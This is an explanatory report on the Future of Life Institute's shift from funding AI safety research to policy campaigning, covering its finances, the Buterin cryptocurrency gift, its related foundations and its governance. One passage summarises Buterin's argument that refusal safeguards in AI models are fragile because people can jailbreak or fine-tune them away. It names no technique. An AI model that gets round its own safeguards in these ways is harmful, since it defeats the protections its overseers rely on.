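# The Future of Life Institute's turn from research funding to policy advocacy and campaigning

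## The institute before 2021

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a US charity that works to reduce the risk of large-scale disaster from powerful technologies, especially artificial intelligence. Five people founded it in spring 2014. Until 2021 it was small and run mostly by volunteers, and it funded AI safety research, convened conferences and published open letters. Then Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave it a fortune in cryptocurrency. It grew into a lobbying and campaigning organization, and by 2026 it was buying mass advertising and demanding a ban on superintelligence.

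### Founders and purpose

The institute's founders were Max Tegmark, a cosmologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), who became president; Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype; Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Cruz; Viktoriya Krakovna, later a research scientist at Google DeepMind; and Meia Chita-Tegmark, Tegmark's wife, who was then a doctoral student at Boston University. Krakovna coordinated the volunteers who did most of the early work. The institute launched publicly on 24 May 2014 with a panel discussion at MIT, moderated by the actor Alan Alda. *FLI launch event @ MIT* (Tegmark, 2014) describes a program that ranged from synthetic biology and personal genetics to economic disparity, near-term AI and autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human decision.

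Tallinn had already helped to found the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, England. CSER's *A new existential risk reduction organisation has launched in Cambridge, Massachusetts* (2014) gives the new body's mission as to "catalyze and support research and initiatives for safeguarding life". An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A war that killed a tenth of the world's people would be a catastrophe but not an existential one if the survivors could rebuild.

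The Future of Life Institute's *About us* page names artificial intelligence, biotechnology and nuclear technology, and says each could do great good if people manage it well but could otherwise push humanity "to the brink of extinction". In the institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016), Tegmark wrote that people learned to limit the risks of weaker technologies such as fire largely by making mistakes, but that planning ahead is the better strategy for nuclear weapons, synthetic biology and future strong AI. This argument assumes that a single mistake with such a technology could be too large to recover from. It leaves open how likely that mistake is and who should do the planning, so it can support funding research as easily as passing laws.

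Two terms for future AI recur in FLI's history. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. In 2015 Open Philanthropy, a US grantmaker that became one of FLI's funders, thought it plausible that developers would build systems of roughly this kind within the century, and that the results could be extremely good or could include catastrophic accidents and deliberate misuse. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people across essentially all cognitive tasks. FLI funded work on it from the start. The institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* includes a project summary by Seth Baum, who proposed to model the steps by which people might build a superintelligence and estimate how likely each one was. The measures he planned to model included government safety requirements.

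### Musk's money and the first grants

FLI's first large undertaking was a conference on the future of AI in Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. Tallinn paid for it alone. The 79 participants included people who built AI systems in universities and companies, and specialists in economics, law and ethics. The meeting produced an open letter calling for research on how to keep AI "robust and beneficial", and a document setting out research priorities. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) lists research leaders from Facebook, IBM and Microsoft among the letter's signatories, along with the founders of DeepMind, the AI company that Google had bought a year earlier.

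Elon Musk, who had attended the conference, committed $10 million, citing "all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". According to CSER (2015), most of the money was to go to technical AI research and the rest to related work in economics, law, ethics and policy. FLI's early influence therefore depended on agreement with the people building AI, including employees of companies it would later try to have regulated.

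FLI set aside $6 million of Musk's gift for a first round of grants and invited proposals. Nearly 300 applicants asked for about $105 million. Open Philanthropy read the applications with the help of a technical adviser, Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. It concluded that good proposals would fail for lack of money and added $1,186,000. The addition also eased a constraint in Musk's gift, which FLI had to pay out at $2 million a year for three years. Funding projects that lasted only one or two years would have left part of the third year's money unused.

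On 1 July 2015 FLI announced 37 awards, which it said totaled about $7 million. The individual sums in its annual report add up to $6.7 million. Thirty-two research projects shared $4.8 million, an average of about $149,000 each. The largest single award, $1.5 million, went to Nick Bostrom at Oxford for a joint Oxford-Cambridge center on AI strategy and policy. Four smaller awards paid for conferences and training.

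Much of the research concerned a problem now called alignment, which is how to make an AI system pursue what its users or designers want. Owain Evans at Oxford proposed algorithms that would infer people's preferences from their choices while correcting for lapses such as procrastination. Existing methods assumed that people always plan perfectly, so they would interpret procrastination as a preference for delay. Paul Christiano at Berkeley studied systems that would act as a human operator would have acted if consulted, which might avoid the need to consult the operator every time. Thomas Dietterich at Oregon State worked on systems that detect when a situation is unlike anything their designers foresaw, and then act more cautiously or ask for help.

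The round also paid for policy research. Peter Asaro at The New School received $116,974 to examine who should be liable when an autonomous system breaks the law or causes harm, and he promised recommendations for policymakers. Heather Roff at the University of Denver received $136,918 to study "meaningful human control" over weapons. FLI published an open letter against autonomous weapons the same summer.

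The fullest outside account of the program's quality comes from Open Philanthropy, but it is not independent, because Open Philanthropy was a partner in the round and let FLI staff review the text before publication. Open Philanthropy praised the speed of the conference, the quality of the proposals and the judgment of the selection panel. It also recorded some friction over FLI's raising money from it while advising it on how good the applications were. There were significantly fewer very strong applications than FLI's figures had implied. The schedule was tight, and FLI told finalists that requests below $100,000 stood a better chance. Open Philanthropy suspected that this pressure on budgets had helped to drive off some strong applicants from leading institutions and to leave deep learning, the method behind today's AI systems, under-represented.

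In 2015, Open Philanthropy was one of FLI's main funders. One of its reservations about the grant was that any work in the field might draw attention to AI risk and so provoke counterproductive regulation, though it expected the grant to reduce that chance on balance.

The Future of Life Institute's *2016 Annual Report* (2017) counted more than 40 academic publications by grantees in the first year and a half. It is much harder to tell whether those papers made any later system safer. Open Philanthropy had said at the outset that it did not expect to be able to judge the projects' success with confidence, because the benefits lay in the long-term growth of the field.

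FLI ran a second grant round in 2018, this time for work on AGI. It awarded $2 million, according to its *2018 Annual Report* (2019), after 181 teams had asked for $47 million. It also continued to hold conferences. In January 2017 it brought academic and company researchers to Asilomar, California, where their discussions led to the Asilomar Principles for AI development. In 2019 it returned to Puerto Rico for a meeting on beneficial AGI.

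### Size and legal form

FLI is a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code. Donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income, but the charity may lobby only within limits and may not support or oppose candidates for office. Many advocacy groups instead choose 501(c)(4) status, which lets them lobby without a cap but gives their donors no deduction. Most 501(c)(3) charities above a certain size must file a Form 990 each year, a public return that lists their income, spending, grants and the pay of their top staff.

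The *Future Of Life Institute* page in ProPublica's database of nonprofit tax filings has the institute's returns from 2014 onward. The figures below are in millions of dollars.

| Year | Income | Spending | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| 2015 | 2.11 | 1.70 | 0.58 |
| 2016 | 3.29 | 2.71 | 1.16 |
| 2017 | 2.31 | 1.95 | 1.51 |
| 2018 | 2.72 | 2.99 | 1.24 |
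| 2019 | 2.38 | 1.28 | 2.35 |
| 2020 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 2.36 |

FLI spent $11.1 million over the seven years. Its tax returns for those years show no officer pay and no other salaries or wages. However, the Future of Life Institute's *2022 Annual Report* (2023) describes the organization before its expansion as largely volunteer-run "with a bare handful of staff". FLI may have paid these staff as contractors, whose fees a Form 990 reports separately from wages. Open Philanthropy considered the all-volunteer model cheap but somewhat risky, and noted that FLI had gone through a heavily publicized grant round without a public relations professional.

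The table probably understates the early grants. FLI's annual report for 2015 gives spending of $2.9 million, 89% of it on AI research grants, while that year's Form 990 shows $1.7 million. FLI made its grants with the help of a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. In such a fund, the sponsoring charity owns the money and the contributor recommends where it should go. If part of the grant money went directly from the fund to the universities, it would not have appeared in FLI's own accounts. That would explain the gap, but FLI's report does not reconcile the two figures.

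FLI's income came from very few people. Its *2017 Annual Report* (2018) records 160 donations in 2017, but only eight donors gave $5,000 or more, and four of those gave at least $100,000. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute* entry lists modest general support grants of $100,000 to $250,000 a year from 2017 to 2020, but the $176,000 awarded in 2020 equaled more than a third of FLI's reported income for that year.

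### Advocacy from the first year

FLI spent most of its early money on research, but it was also an advocate almost from the start. A research funder pays people to find things out, and may have no view on what they should conclude. An advocate tries to change what the public, a profession or a government thinks or does about an issue. Lobbying is advocacy aimed at getting a particular law passed, amended or stopped by persuading the people who decide on it.

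The Future of Life Institute's *Summer 2015 Newsletter* (2015) led with the research grants, followed by an open letter calling for a global ban on offensive autonomous weapons. By the end of that year, the weapons letter had over 22,000 signatures, compared with about 8,600 for the January letter on AI research and about 1,000 for a third letter, on AI and the digital economy. FLI also took up nuclear weapons late in 2015. Its aims there were political: much smaller arsenals, an end to hair-trigger alert, and a stigma on building new weapons. It planned tools to help people find out whether their mutual funds invested in nuclear weapons production.

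In 2017 the United Nations adopted a treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons. According to its *Our history* page, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) gathered the support of 3,700 scientists in 100 countries, including 30 Nobel laureates, and presented a video during the proceedings. That November it released *Slaughterbots*, a short film about autonomous weapons. In its report for 2017, FLI credited its new website on the subject with helping to double its reach. A pledge against such weapons followed in 2018, and 3,187 individuals and 244 organizations had signed it by the end of the year.

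FLI was already measuring its success by political effects. Its report for 2018 listed legislative resolutions among the year's headline figures, including the California legislature's endorsement of the Asilomar Principles. Two years earlier, it had written that White House reports on AI cited its 2015 letters, and that the weapons letter had "contributed to" a United Nations decision to set up a group of government experts on the subject. The claim about the UN decision is harder to verify than the citations, because governments and other campaigners were also pressing for action, and FLI offered no evidence of what would have happened without its letter.

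FLI's advocacy before 2021 cost little. A letter signed by thousands of scientists needs a text, a website and good connections, and FLI had famous advisers and founders with wide academic contacts. In 2015 it put 3% of its spending into outreach and 5% into conferences. These small shares suggest that little of the advocacy involved paid professionals, but they are a poor measure of how much advocacy FLI did.

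By 2020 research grants no longer dominated FLI's activity. In June of that year FLI published an open letter to the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, asking it to account for future AI capabilities when preparing regulation and to resist industry lobbying. The letter drew just over 120 signatures, some from leading AI researchers. In August FLI began a campaign on autonomous weapons with a formal policy position. It spent $468,809 that year, its lowest total since 2014.

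## The 2021 cryptocurrency gift and where the money went

FLI received $481,825 in contributions in 2020 and $670.5 million in 2021. Almost all of the increase came from Vitalik Buterin, who gave FLI a cryptocurrency he had never asked for. By the end of 2022, FLI had passed most of the money to other organizations, including two it had just created. One of those two has supplied almost all of FLI's income since 2024.

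### How Buterin came to own the tokens

Shiba Inu is a memecoin, a cryptocurrency that is based on an internet joke and has little supporting its price except people's wish to hold it. It is a token on Ethereum, where anyone who knows an account's public address can send tokens there without the owner's consent. Shiba Inu's creators sent Buterin an enormous quantity of their new coin this way. Bitcoinist's *Vitalik Buterin’s SHIB Gift Backfires?* describes the transfer as a marketing stunt, which let the creators advertise that "Vitalik owns half of our supply". Buyers who assumed that he would never sell could also regard half of the coins as permanently off the market.

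In 2021 Buterin gave part of this holding to FLI. The gift was hard to value because a token's quoted price is only the price of the latest trade, which may have been small. Multiplying that price by the number of tokens in a huge holding gives an accurate value only if buyers exist for all of them at that price.

A simplified example shows how large the error can be. Many Ethereum tokens trade through automated pools. Suppose a pool holds T tokens and E units of ether, Ethereum's own currency, and a fixed rule keeps the product of the two amounts constant. Ignoring fees, someone who puts in S tokens can take out E × S / (T + S) ether. At the quoted price before the sale, E / T, those tokens were worth E × S / T, so the seller gets only T / (T + S) of their paper value. Someone who sells a hundredth as many tokens as the pool holds gets about 99% of the paper value, someone who sells as many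 as it holds gets half, and someone who sells 25 times as many gets less than 4%. Selling slowly helps, because new buyers can bring in more ether between sales, but the price may collapse in the meantime.

According to Bitcoinist, Buterin assumed that FLI could turn only $10 million to $25 million of the gift into cash.

### From $665.8 million on paper to about $500 million

The best-known figure for the gift, $665.8 million, appears in InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute (FLI)*, a profile from a conservative watchdog group. It closely matches FLI's tax return. Intellispect, a site that republishes nonprofit filings, lists total contributions of $670,530,459 for 2021, of which $665,882,523 was non-cash. The remaining $4.6 million was cash.

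Both totals differ from the amount FLI obtained by selling the tokens. According to its *Financial Statements* for 2025, FLI records a contribution at its fair value on receipt and reports a separate loss if it later sells the asset for less. ProPublica lists a loss of $123.6 million on asset sales in 2021, which reduced the year's total revenue to $549.5 million, and another loss of $90.0 million in 2022.

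Buterin has said that FLI cashed out about $500 million. The tax figures are consistent with this but do not prove it. The non-cash gifts come to $542.3 million after subtracting the 2021 loss, and $452.3 million after subtracting the 2022 loss as well. The returns cannot be used to narrow this range, because each year's loss covers everything FLI sold, including any securities it had bought with money from the tokens. Share and bond prices fell along with cryptocurrencies in 2022, so some of that year's loss may not have come from Shiba Inu.

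FLI seems to have sold most of the tokens quickly. At the end of 2021, about 77% of its assets were in cash and savings ($78.0 million) and securities ($335.0 million). FLI listed almost all of the rest, $123.9 million, as "other assets", which may have included unsold cryptocurrency, since the form has no separate line for it. A year later, FLI's digital assets were worth $28,400.

If the $500 million figure is right, FLI realized about 75% of the value it had recorded for the gift. Buterin's forecast implied that it would realize between 1.5% and 3.8%. FLI's tax returns give only the net result of each year's sales, so they do not show the individual trades or how FLI avoided the collapse he expected.

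### The transfers of 2022

FLI's net assets fell from $537.1 million to $11.6 million during 2022. The main reason was the $372.7 million it gave away in "grants to charitable organizations", according to the Future of Life Institute's *Statements of Financial Position* for 2022 and 2023. It spent $6.3 million on everything else that year.

Investment losses account for the rest of the fall. The Form 990 for 2022 reports a net loss of $464.7 million, while net assets fell by $525.5 million, which is $60.8 million more. The figures differ because a charity counts an investment loss in its Form 990 revenue only when it sells the asset. If an asset loses value while the charity still owns it, the charity deducts this unrealized loss directly from net assets.

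FLI's own statements combine realized and unrealized losses in a single figure of $150.8 million. Subtracting the $90.0 million that FLI lost on sales leaves $60.8 million of unrealized losses, which explains the gap almost exactly. The two documents' expense totals also differ by about $9,000. FLI held only $11.4 million in investments at the end of the year, so most of the unrealized loss was probably on assets that it gave away rather than sold.

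The largest known grant, $162,587,667, established the Lightcone Foundation. Another grant, of $25,025,000, established and funded the Future of Life Foundation. Both are related organizations, meaning they are legally separate from FLI but share directors or control with it. The Lightcone Foundation is not Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs the forum LessWrong.

Kindora, a commercial database of grantmakers, wrongly dates both grants to 2025. Lightcone's first tax return, republished on the site Siviq, covers 2022, gives that year as the date of Lightcone's formation and lists receipts of $162,587,667 from related organizations. The Future of Life Foundation's 2022 return, also on Siviq, likewise matches its grant to the dollar. Kindora also assigns FLI's 2021 grants to 2024, so its dates are probably not the years in which FLI made the grants.

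Lightcone received $112.6 million in publicly traded securities and another $50.0 million, presumably in cash. It had no employees. Its stated purpose was to support the mission of the Future of Life Foundation, mainly by making grants. Its only grant in 2022 was $10 million to the Silicon Valley Community Foundation for a donor-advised fund. After that grant and a fall in the market, Lightcone had $147.7 million, most of it in public securities, with smaller amounts in hedge funds and privately held companies. The Future of Life Foundation spent nothing in its first year and kept its $25 million in cash and savings.

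These two grants make up about half of the $372.7 million. Grantable, another grants database, records five grants for 2022 but does not name them all. Its yearly totals and Kindora's list of recipients together indicate that the other three went to the Improve the News Foundation ($2.95 million), the Biocomplexity Survival Alliance ($1.1 million) and the Good Ventures Foundation ($161,865). The five add up to $191.8 million, which leaves $180.9 million without a named recipient in either database.

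Some of that money may have gone to donor-advised funds. FLI had used one at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation since its early grant rounds, and it gave that foundation $10 million in 2021 to support FLI's mission. FLI's report for 2022 lists grants by "amount recommended", the usual term for grants from such funds. They include $1 million for the Foresight Institute, a technology nonprofit, and $450,000 for the University of California, Berkeley. Neither grant appears among FLI's direct grants for that year, so the money probably came from another account.

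This explanation may not account for the whole $180.9 million. A US charity lists the sponsor of a donor-advised fund in the same part of its return as its other US recipients. Lightcone appears in the databases from that part of the return, so a transfer of comparable size to a US sponsor should have appeared there too. The databases would be more likely to omit a grant to a foreign organization, because charities report foreign grants on a separate schedule and every recent recipient in Kindora's list is in the United States. The schedules attached to FLI's full 2022 return would settle the question.

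FLI's 2022 annual report disclosed much less about the transfers than its accounts did. The report mentioned "a major organizational restructuring" and listed total expenditure of $4.4 million under FLI activities, but did not mention the grants to Lightcone or the Future of Life Foundation. Charities often keep an endowment in a separate body, for example to protect it from lawsuits against the operating organization. But a supporter who read only the annual report would not have learned that FLI had moved several hundred million dollars that year.

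### How the money returned

Lightcone soon began to fund FLI. FLI's *Audited Financial Statements* for 2023 and 2024 record gifts of investments worth $4.25 million and $21.05 million respectively. Kindora lists two grants from Lightcone to FLI for exactly those sums. In 2025 Lightcone gave FLI $45,197,838, by far its largest grant to the organization to date.

The table gives FLI's finances for the five years in millions of dollars. Contributions include the grants from Lightcone.

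| Year | Contributions | Grants made | Other spending | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 670.5 | 13.5 | 2.5 | 537.1 |
| 2022 | 0.02 | 372.7 | 6.3 | 11.6 |
| 2023 | 4.9 | 9.2 | 7.1 | 1.2 |
| 2024 | 21.1 | 7.3 | 10.1 | 5.1 |
| 2025 | 45.2 | 26.7 | 19.5 | 4.3 |

FLI spent $475.0 million over this period, but most of that was the 2022 transfers, and some of the money in the table appears twice. Money that FLI gave to Lightcone in 2022 and received back in 2025 counts first as a grant, then as a contribution, and again as spending when FLI used it. FLI made a further grant of $6.5 million to Lightcone, apparently in 2023, the same year Lightcone gave FLI $4.25 million.

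The auditors noted that one donor accounted for 99% of FLI's revenue and other support in 2025. They did not name the donor in that note, but only Lightcone's grants were large enough. FLI says on its website that it has received more than 1,800 donations since 2014 and aims to diversify its funding, but all other contributors together gave $36,821 in 2025, enough to cover only a few hours of its spending.

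FLI does not always present Lightcone's money as income. On its *Finances* page, FLI says it did limited fundraising in 2025 and covered the difference between income and expenditure from "our funds functioning as an endowment". Its audited accounts treat the same money as a contribution from another organization. Similarly, according to InfluenceWatch, FLI declared income of $624,714 for 2023 in the European Union's register of lobbyists, which is exactly its total contributions for that year minus Lightcone's $4.25 million.

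Both descriptions have some basis. Lightcone is legally separate, and FLI's balance sheet shows no claim on its assets. In practice, though, FLI depends on it as an endowment. The $4.3 million that FLI had at the end of 2025 would have lasted about five weeks at that year's rate of spending. Lightcone had $174.4 million in total assets, more than at the end of 2022, according to Kindora's summary of its most recent return, which seems to cover 2024.

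FLI spent $46.2 million in 2025, nearly a hundred times its spending in 2020.

| Category, 2025 | Millions of dollars | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Grants to charitable organizations | 26.7 | 58% |
| Contract and professional fees | 6.5 | 14% |
| Media and outreach | 5.8 | 13% |
| Personnel | 5.0 | 11% |
| Events and travel | 1.7 | 4% |
| Office and other expenses | 0.5 | 1% |

Grants were still the largest item, but they can pay for campaigning as well as research, so their share does not measure how much of FLI's money supported advocacy. The change is clearer in FLI's own activities. Its spending on marketing and communications rose from $1.0 million in 2023 to $1.9 million in 2024 and $5.8 million in 2025, and its payroll roughly doubled from 2023 to 2025.

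### Buterin's break with FLI

On 13 March 2026 Buterin described his relationship with FLI in a post on X, which Bitcoinist quoted at length. He wrote that FLI had presented him with a comprehensive roadmap in 2021 that covered biological, nuclear and AI risks, as well as work for peace and "pro-epistemics", by which he meant helping people find out what is true when others are trying to mislead them. He said FLI had since turned to large-scale political and cultural advocacy on AI, which he considered materially different from the plan he had supported.

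His main concern was that well-funded political campaigns could produce solutions that were "both authoritarian and fragile", even if nobody intended it. His example was biosafety, where he said FLI's main approach was to build restrictions into AI models and the machines that synthesize biological material, so that they would refuse dangerous requests. He called this fragile because people can jailbreak a model, by phrasing a request so that it gets past the restrictions, or fine-tune it, by training it further until the restrictions no longer work.

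Buterin then described how such a policy could become authoritarian. If restrictions fail whenever people can modify a model, supporters of those restrictions have a reason to ban open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify. The next step might be to help one trusted company achieve global dominance and stop everyone else from catching up, which he warned would make enemies of the rest of the world.

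The argument is right that safeguards are easy to remove from a model that anyone can retrain, although they may still stop people who lack the skill or patience to remove them. Its last step does not follow from FLI's stated aims. By 2026 FLI was calling for a ban on superintelligence, which would apply to every company, and it refuses donations from companies trying to build AGI. But Buterin's warning was about unintended results, so FLI's aims do not fully answer it. A government with the power to enforce such a ban could use that power selectively.

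But he praised the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which FLI had supported, as a good philosophical way forward because it opposed concentrating power through AI and sought to keep people in charge.

Buterin's complaint about the original roadmap raises a question of donor intent. A charity must respect the restrictions a donor places on a gift, but it has no such duty toward unstated expectations. FLI described the gift as unconditional in its report for 2022, more than two years before Buterin's post, and still does on its website. Stronger evidence comes from its return for 2021, prepared long before the dispute, in which FLI classified all $537.1 million of its net assets as free of donor restrictions. Buterin does not dispute this in the remarks Bitcoinist quotes. Lightcone, by contrast, reported that all of its net assets at the end of 2022 carried donor restrictions, so the money was more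 restricted after it left FLI than when Buterin gave it.

The gift carried no legal condition, but whether FLI followed the plan it had presented is a separate question. Some of its later spending fits Buterin's description of that plan. FLI and Lightcone have together given about $16.3 million to the Improve the News Foundation, partly for "truth-finding tools", and FLI has paid for research into the consequences of nuclear war. FLI also did advocacy before Buterin's gift. It had campaigned against autonomous weapons for years, and in 2021 it gave $120,000 to The Future Society, another nonprofit, for advocacy on the EU's AI Act.

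The scale and emphasis of FLI's work changed after the gift. In 2022, FLI reported spending $4.4 million on its activities, of which 15%, or roughly $660,000, went to staff working on EU and US advocacy. In 2025, it spent nearly nine times that amount on media and outreach alone. Buterin could have known in 2021 that FLI lobbied, but he could not easily have foreseen a campaign of this size, particularly if he thought FLI would raise no more than $25 million from his tokens.

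FLI says that Buterin, whom it calls "our largest donor by far", has no formal or informal role in its decisions. That protects it from the charge that a cryptocurrency billionaire sets its policy, but it also left him no way to change the policy except by criticizing it in public.

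## Who controls the institute

A board of five directors has authority over FLI: Max Tegmark, Meia Chita-Tegmark, Anthony Aguirre, Jaan Tallinn and Viktoriya Krakovna. They also founded FLI, and its tax returns from 2014 to 2024 list no other board members. Some of the directors also help run the legally separate organizations that fund FLI, share its costs or receive its grants.

### The board and its officers

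FLI has no members or shareholders. Its 2024 tax return, republished on Siviq, shows that nobody outside the board can appoint directors or veto the board's decisions. The directors therefore choose their own successors, as at many US charities, though they have apparently never had to do so.

The same return lists two of the five directors as independent. Broadly, a director counts as independent on a Form 990 only if neither the director nor a close relative receives significant pay from, or does significant business with, the charity or its related organizations. Aguirre draws a salary from FLI, Tegmark's pay came from a related organization that year, and Chita-Tegmark is married to Tegmark. The two independent directors are therefore almost certainly Tallinn and Krakovna.

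This test concerns money, so a founder or donor can pass it. Tallinn has given money to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which says he takes part in decisions under the same conflict rules as the other directors and that no other donor influences its positions. Krakovna went on to work for Google DeepMind, which is trying to build AGI. FLI refuses donations from such companies, but that rule does not cover where its directors work.

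FLI says its staff develop its policy positions and the board makes sure they fit the mission. The two are not fully separate, because Aguirre leads the staff and also votes on the board. The Tegmarks hold two of the five board votes, so they need one more for a majority.

Tegmark was president from the start. The 2021 return lists Aguirre as secretary, and the 2022 return lists him as executive director, with his reported hours rising from 15 to 38 a week. Tegmark signed the institute's *2024 Annual Report* (2026) as president and Aguirre signed it as executive director. The institute's *Our people* page now lists Tegmark as founder and chair, Aguirre as president and chief executive, and Chita-Tegmark as board secretary.

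The date of the change is unclear. FLI's auditors still referred to an executive director on 16 June 2026, and the Future of Life Institute's *Anthony Aguirre* profile gives his new title at the top but the old one in the biography. Aguirre had already been in charge of daily work for some time. Civic Intelligence's *Max Tegmark*, which collects tax-return entries by name, shows Tegmark working 33 hours a week for FLI in 2022 and 2023. FLI's return for 2024 lists 16 hours a week for Tegmark and 38 for Aguirre.

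### The related organizations

According to the 2025 audit, FLI's executive director sits on the boards of seven other nonprofits. The audit also records money owed by another nonprofit, the Beneficial AI Foundation, where Tegmark is president and treasurer.

| Organization | What it does | Tax status | FLI directors identified on its board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Foundation | Develops and supports new institutions | 501(c)(3) | Aguirre, Chita-Tegmark |
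| Lightcone Foundation | Makes grants to support the Future of Life Foundation's mission | 501(c)(3) | Aguirre, Tegmark |
| Beneficial AI Foundation | Works to prevent harm from AI, partly through grants | Charity; gifts are tax-deductible | Tegmark |
| Wise Ancestors | Conserves biodiversity | 501(c)(3) | Aguirre |
| Future of Life Action and Research | Advocacy arm, useful because a charity's own lobbying is capped | Not stated | Aguirre |
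| Future of Life Europe | European affiliate, to judge by its name | Not stated | Aguirre |
| Future of Life Asia | Asian affiliate, to judge by its name | Not stated | Aguirre |
| Windfall Trust | Sharing the economic gains from AI, to judge by its name | Not stated | Aguirre |

On paper, FLI exists to support the Future of Life Foundation, a body it created in 2022. The reason is probably US tax law, which treats a charity as a private foundation unless it qualifies for another category. Private foundations face stricter rules, including a tax on lobbying expenses that makes ordinary lobbying impractical. Most charities avoid this status by raising money from a broad public. FLI probably could not do so, because a single donor provides almost all of its income.

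A charity can also avoid private-foundation status by supporting another charity that qualifies. In its 2024 return, FLI describes itself as a "Type II" supporting organization of the Future of Life Foundation, which means the same people control both. FLI also confirmed that a majority of its directors made up a majority of the Foundation's board, so at least three of FLI's five directors must have served on both boards that year. Cause IQ's *Future of Life Foundation* lists only two of them, Aguirre as president and Chita-Tegmark as treasurer, but its data come from the 2022 return.

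GiveRadar's *Lightcone Foundation* puts Lightcone, which holds the endowment, in the same tax category. Lightcone supports the Future of Life Foundation by paying FLI. Kindora's *Lightcone Foundation* lists the purpose of Lightcone's 2024 grant to FLI as charitable work "in support of the Future of Life Foundation's mission".

FLI's directors are on both sides of these grants. Lucido's *Lightcone Foundation* reports four unpaid officers and board members in 2022. Tegmark was president and, according to Civic Intelligence's *Anthony Aguirre*, Aguirre was secretary. Lightcone's return for that year, on Siviq, also discloses a family relationship, so Chita-Tegmark was probably the third. 501c3Lookup's *Lightcone Foundation* gives an address in Sparks, Nevada, in care of Tegmark. Lightcone could legally refuse to fund FLI, but that would take a disagreement among the founders.

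FLI also pays some salaries and other bills for related organizations, which then owe it the money. These debts grew from $135,815 at the end of 2023 to $551,333 in 2024 and $1,125,225 in 2025, when they made up a fifth of FLI's total assets. The Future of Life Foundation owed $959,308 of the 2025 total, while FLI owed the Foundation $430,343 for consulting fees the Foundation had paid on its behalf. The two organizations also share an address in Campbell, California, where Aguirre keeps FLI's books.

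The Beneficial AI Foundation is much smaller than Lightcone. Grantable's *Beneficial Ai Foundation* shows assets of about $721,000 in 2024 and two grants totaling $360,000, and Cause IQ lists no full-time employees.

The audit's list omits some nonprofits that FLI's directors help to run. Tegmark has been president of the Improve the News Foundation since at least 2020, and Aguirre has sat on the board of the Biocomplexity Survival Alliance since 2022. Both organizations have received FLI grants. Civic Intelligence matches people only by name, but its entries for FLI and Lightcone agree with other records. Neither organization paid either man, but the grants gave each of them more resources for a project he helped to run.

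### Pay

FLI paid its directors nothing for its first seven years. The table shows the pay, in dollars and excluding benefits, of the three directors who were later paid, as ProPublica reports it from FLI's tax returns.

| Year | Aguirre | Tegmark | Chita-Tegmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014–2020 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2021 | 62,118 | 0 | 0 |
| 2022 | 391,144 | 466,421 | 91,827 |
| 2023 | 466,686 | 409,755, from a related organization | 27,077 |
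| 2024 | 474,839 | 457,840, from a related organization | 0 |

Aguirre's pay, benefits and other compensation totaled $513,622 in 2024. The next-highest-paid employee earned $260,134 before benefits. Tallinn and Krakovna received no pay in any year.

It is unclear who has paid Tegmark since 2022. The Beneficial AI Foundation's return for 2024 shows no pay from the Foundation itself, but lists the same $457,840 in a column that Civic Intelligence labels "benefits", seemingly in error. The column probably records pay from related organizations, because in Lightcone's 2022 return it contains exactly what FLI paid Tegmark and Aguirre that year. If so, a third organization paid Tegmark in 2024. It may have been the Future of Life Foundation, which had the cash and has paid consulting fees on FLI's behalf.

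In 2025, FLI paid one director $470,826 through its payroll and one director $333,185 in consulting fees "for various services", according to the Future of Life Institute audit, which does not name the recipients. The salary is almost certainly Aguirre's, since he was the only director on the payroll in 2024. Tegmark is a plausible recipient of the consulting fees, but the accounts do not confirm this.

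FLI's pay is high for a charity of its size, although the available comparison is rough. Siviq ranks FLI's top officer pay in 2024 above that of 91% of similar nonprofits, a group it selected itself from charities in the same field and in the $10 million to $25 million range. One of the four examples it displays had less than $2 million in revenue, 91% below FLI's, so the group may be too loose for an exact ranking. FLI's spending more than doubled in 2025, while the salary it paid its highest-paid director changed little.

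A subcommittee of independent directors sets pay. According to the 2024 return, it considered pay for similar jobs at US nonprofits of comparable size and what the person had earned previously. The institute has only two independent directors, Tallinn and Krakovna, so they almost certainly make up the subcommittee. Both have worked with Tegmark and Aguirre since 2014.

### Conflict rules

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) adopted its current *Conflict of Interest Policy* on 24 February 2024. A director with a possible conflict must disclose it and the relevant facts to the board, then leave the room while the other directors decide whether the conflict is real. If they decide it is, the director leaves again while they discuss and vote on the transaction. They must consider whether the transaction is fair, in FLI's interest, and the best that FLI could reasonably obtain.

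The policy is broad in some respects. It treats even the appearance of a competing duty as a potential conflict, and it covers spouses and other close relatives. It also excludes from pay decisions anyone who gets a substantial part of their income from FLI, directly or indirectly.

Two provisions are more lenient toward related organizations. When FLI develops a project with another organization, a director's position there does not in itself create a conflict of interest. When FLI shares an employee with another organization, it may let that organization set the pay, provided FLI's board finds that the other organization has a sound process. These rules are practical for a group that shares people and costs, but they also mean that FLI's board can rely on a decision made by an affiliate with some of the same directors.

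Recusal works poorly when several directors have the same interest. If Tegmark, Chita-Tegmark and Aguirre all withdrew from a decision about Lightcone, only Tallinn and Krakovna would remain, and one of them may be the fourth person in Lightcone's 2022 return. FLI reported identifying no conflicts for 2024, and Lightcone reported identifying none for 2022, the year FLI endowed it. Those reports are defensible if a conflict means private gain, but they are less reassuring about whether anyone on either board represented a different interest.

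ProPublica marks FLI's 2022 tax return as reporting conflict-of-interest transactions. These can include payments to a director's relative as well as business deals, so the flag alone is not evidence of wrongdoing.

### What outsiders can and cannot see

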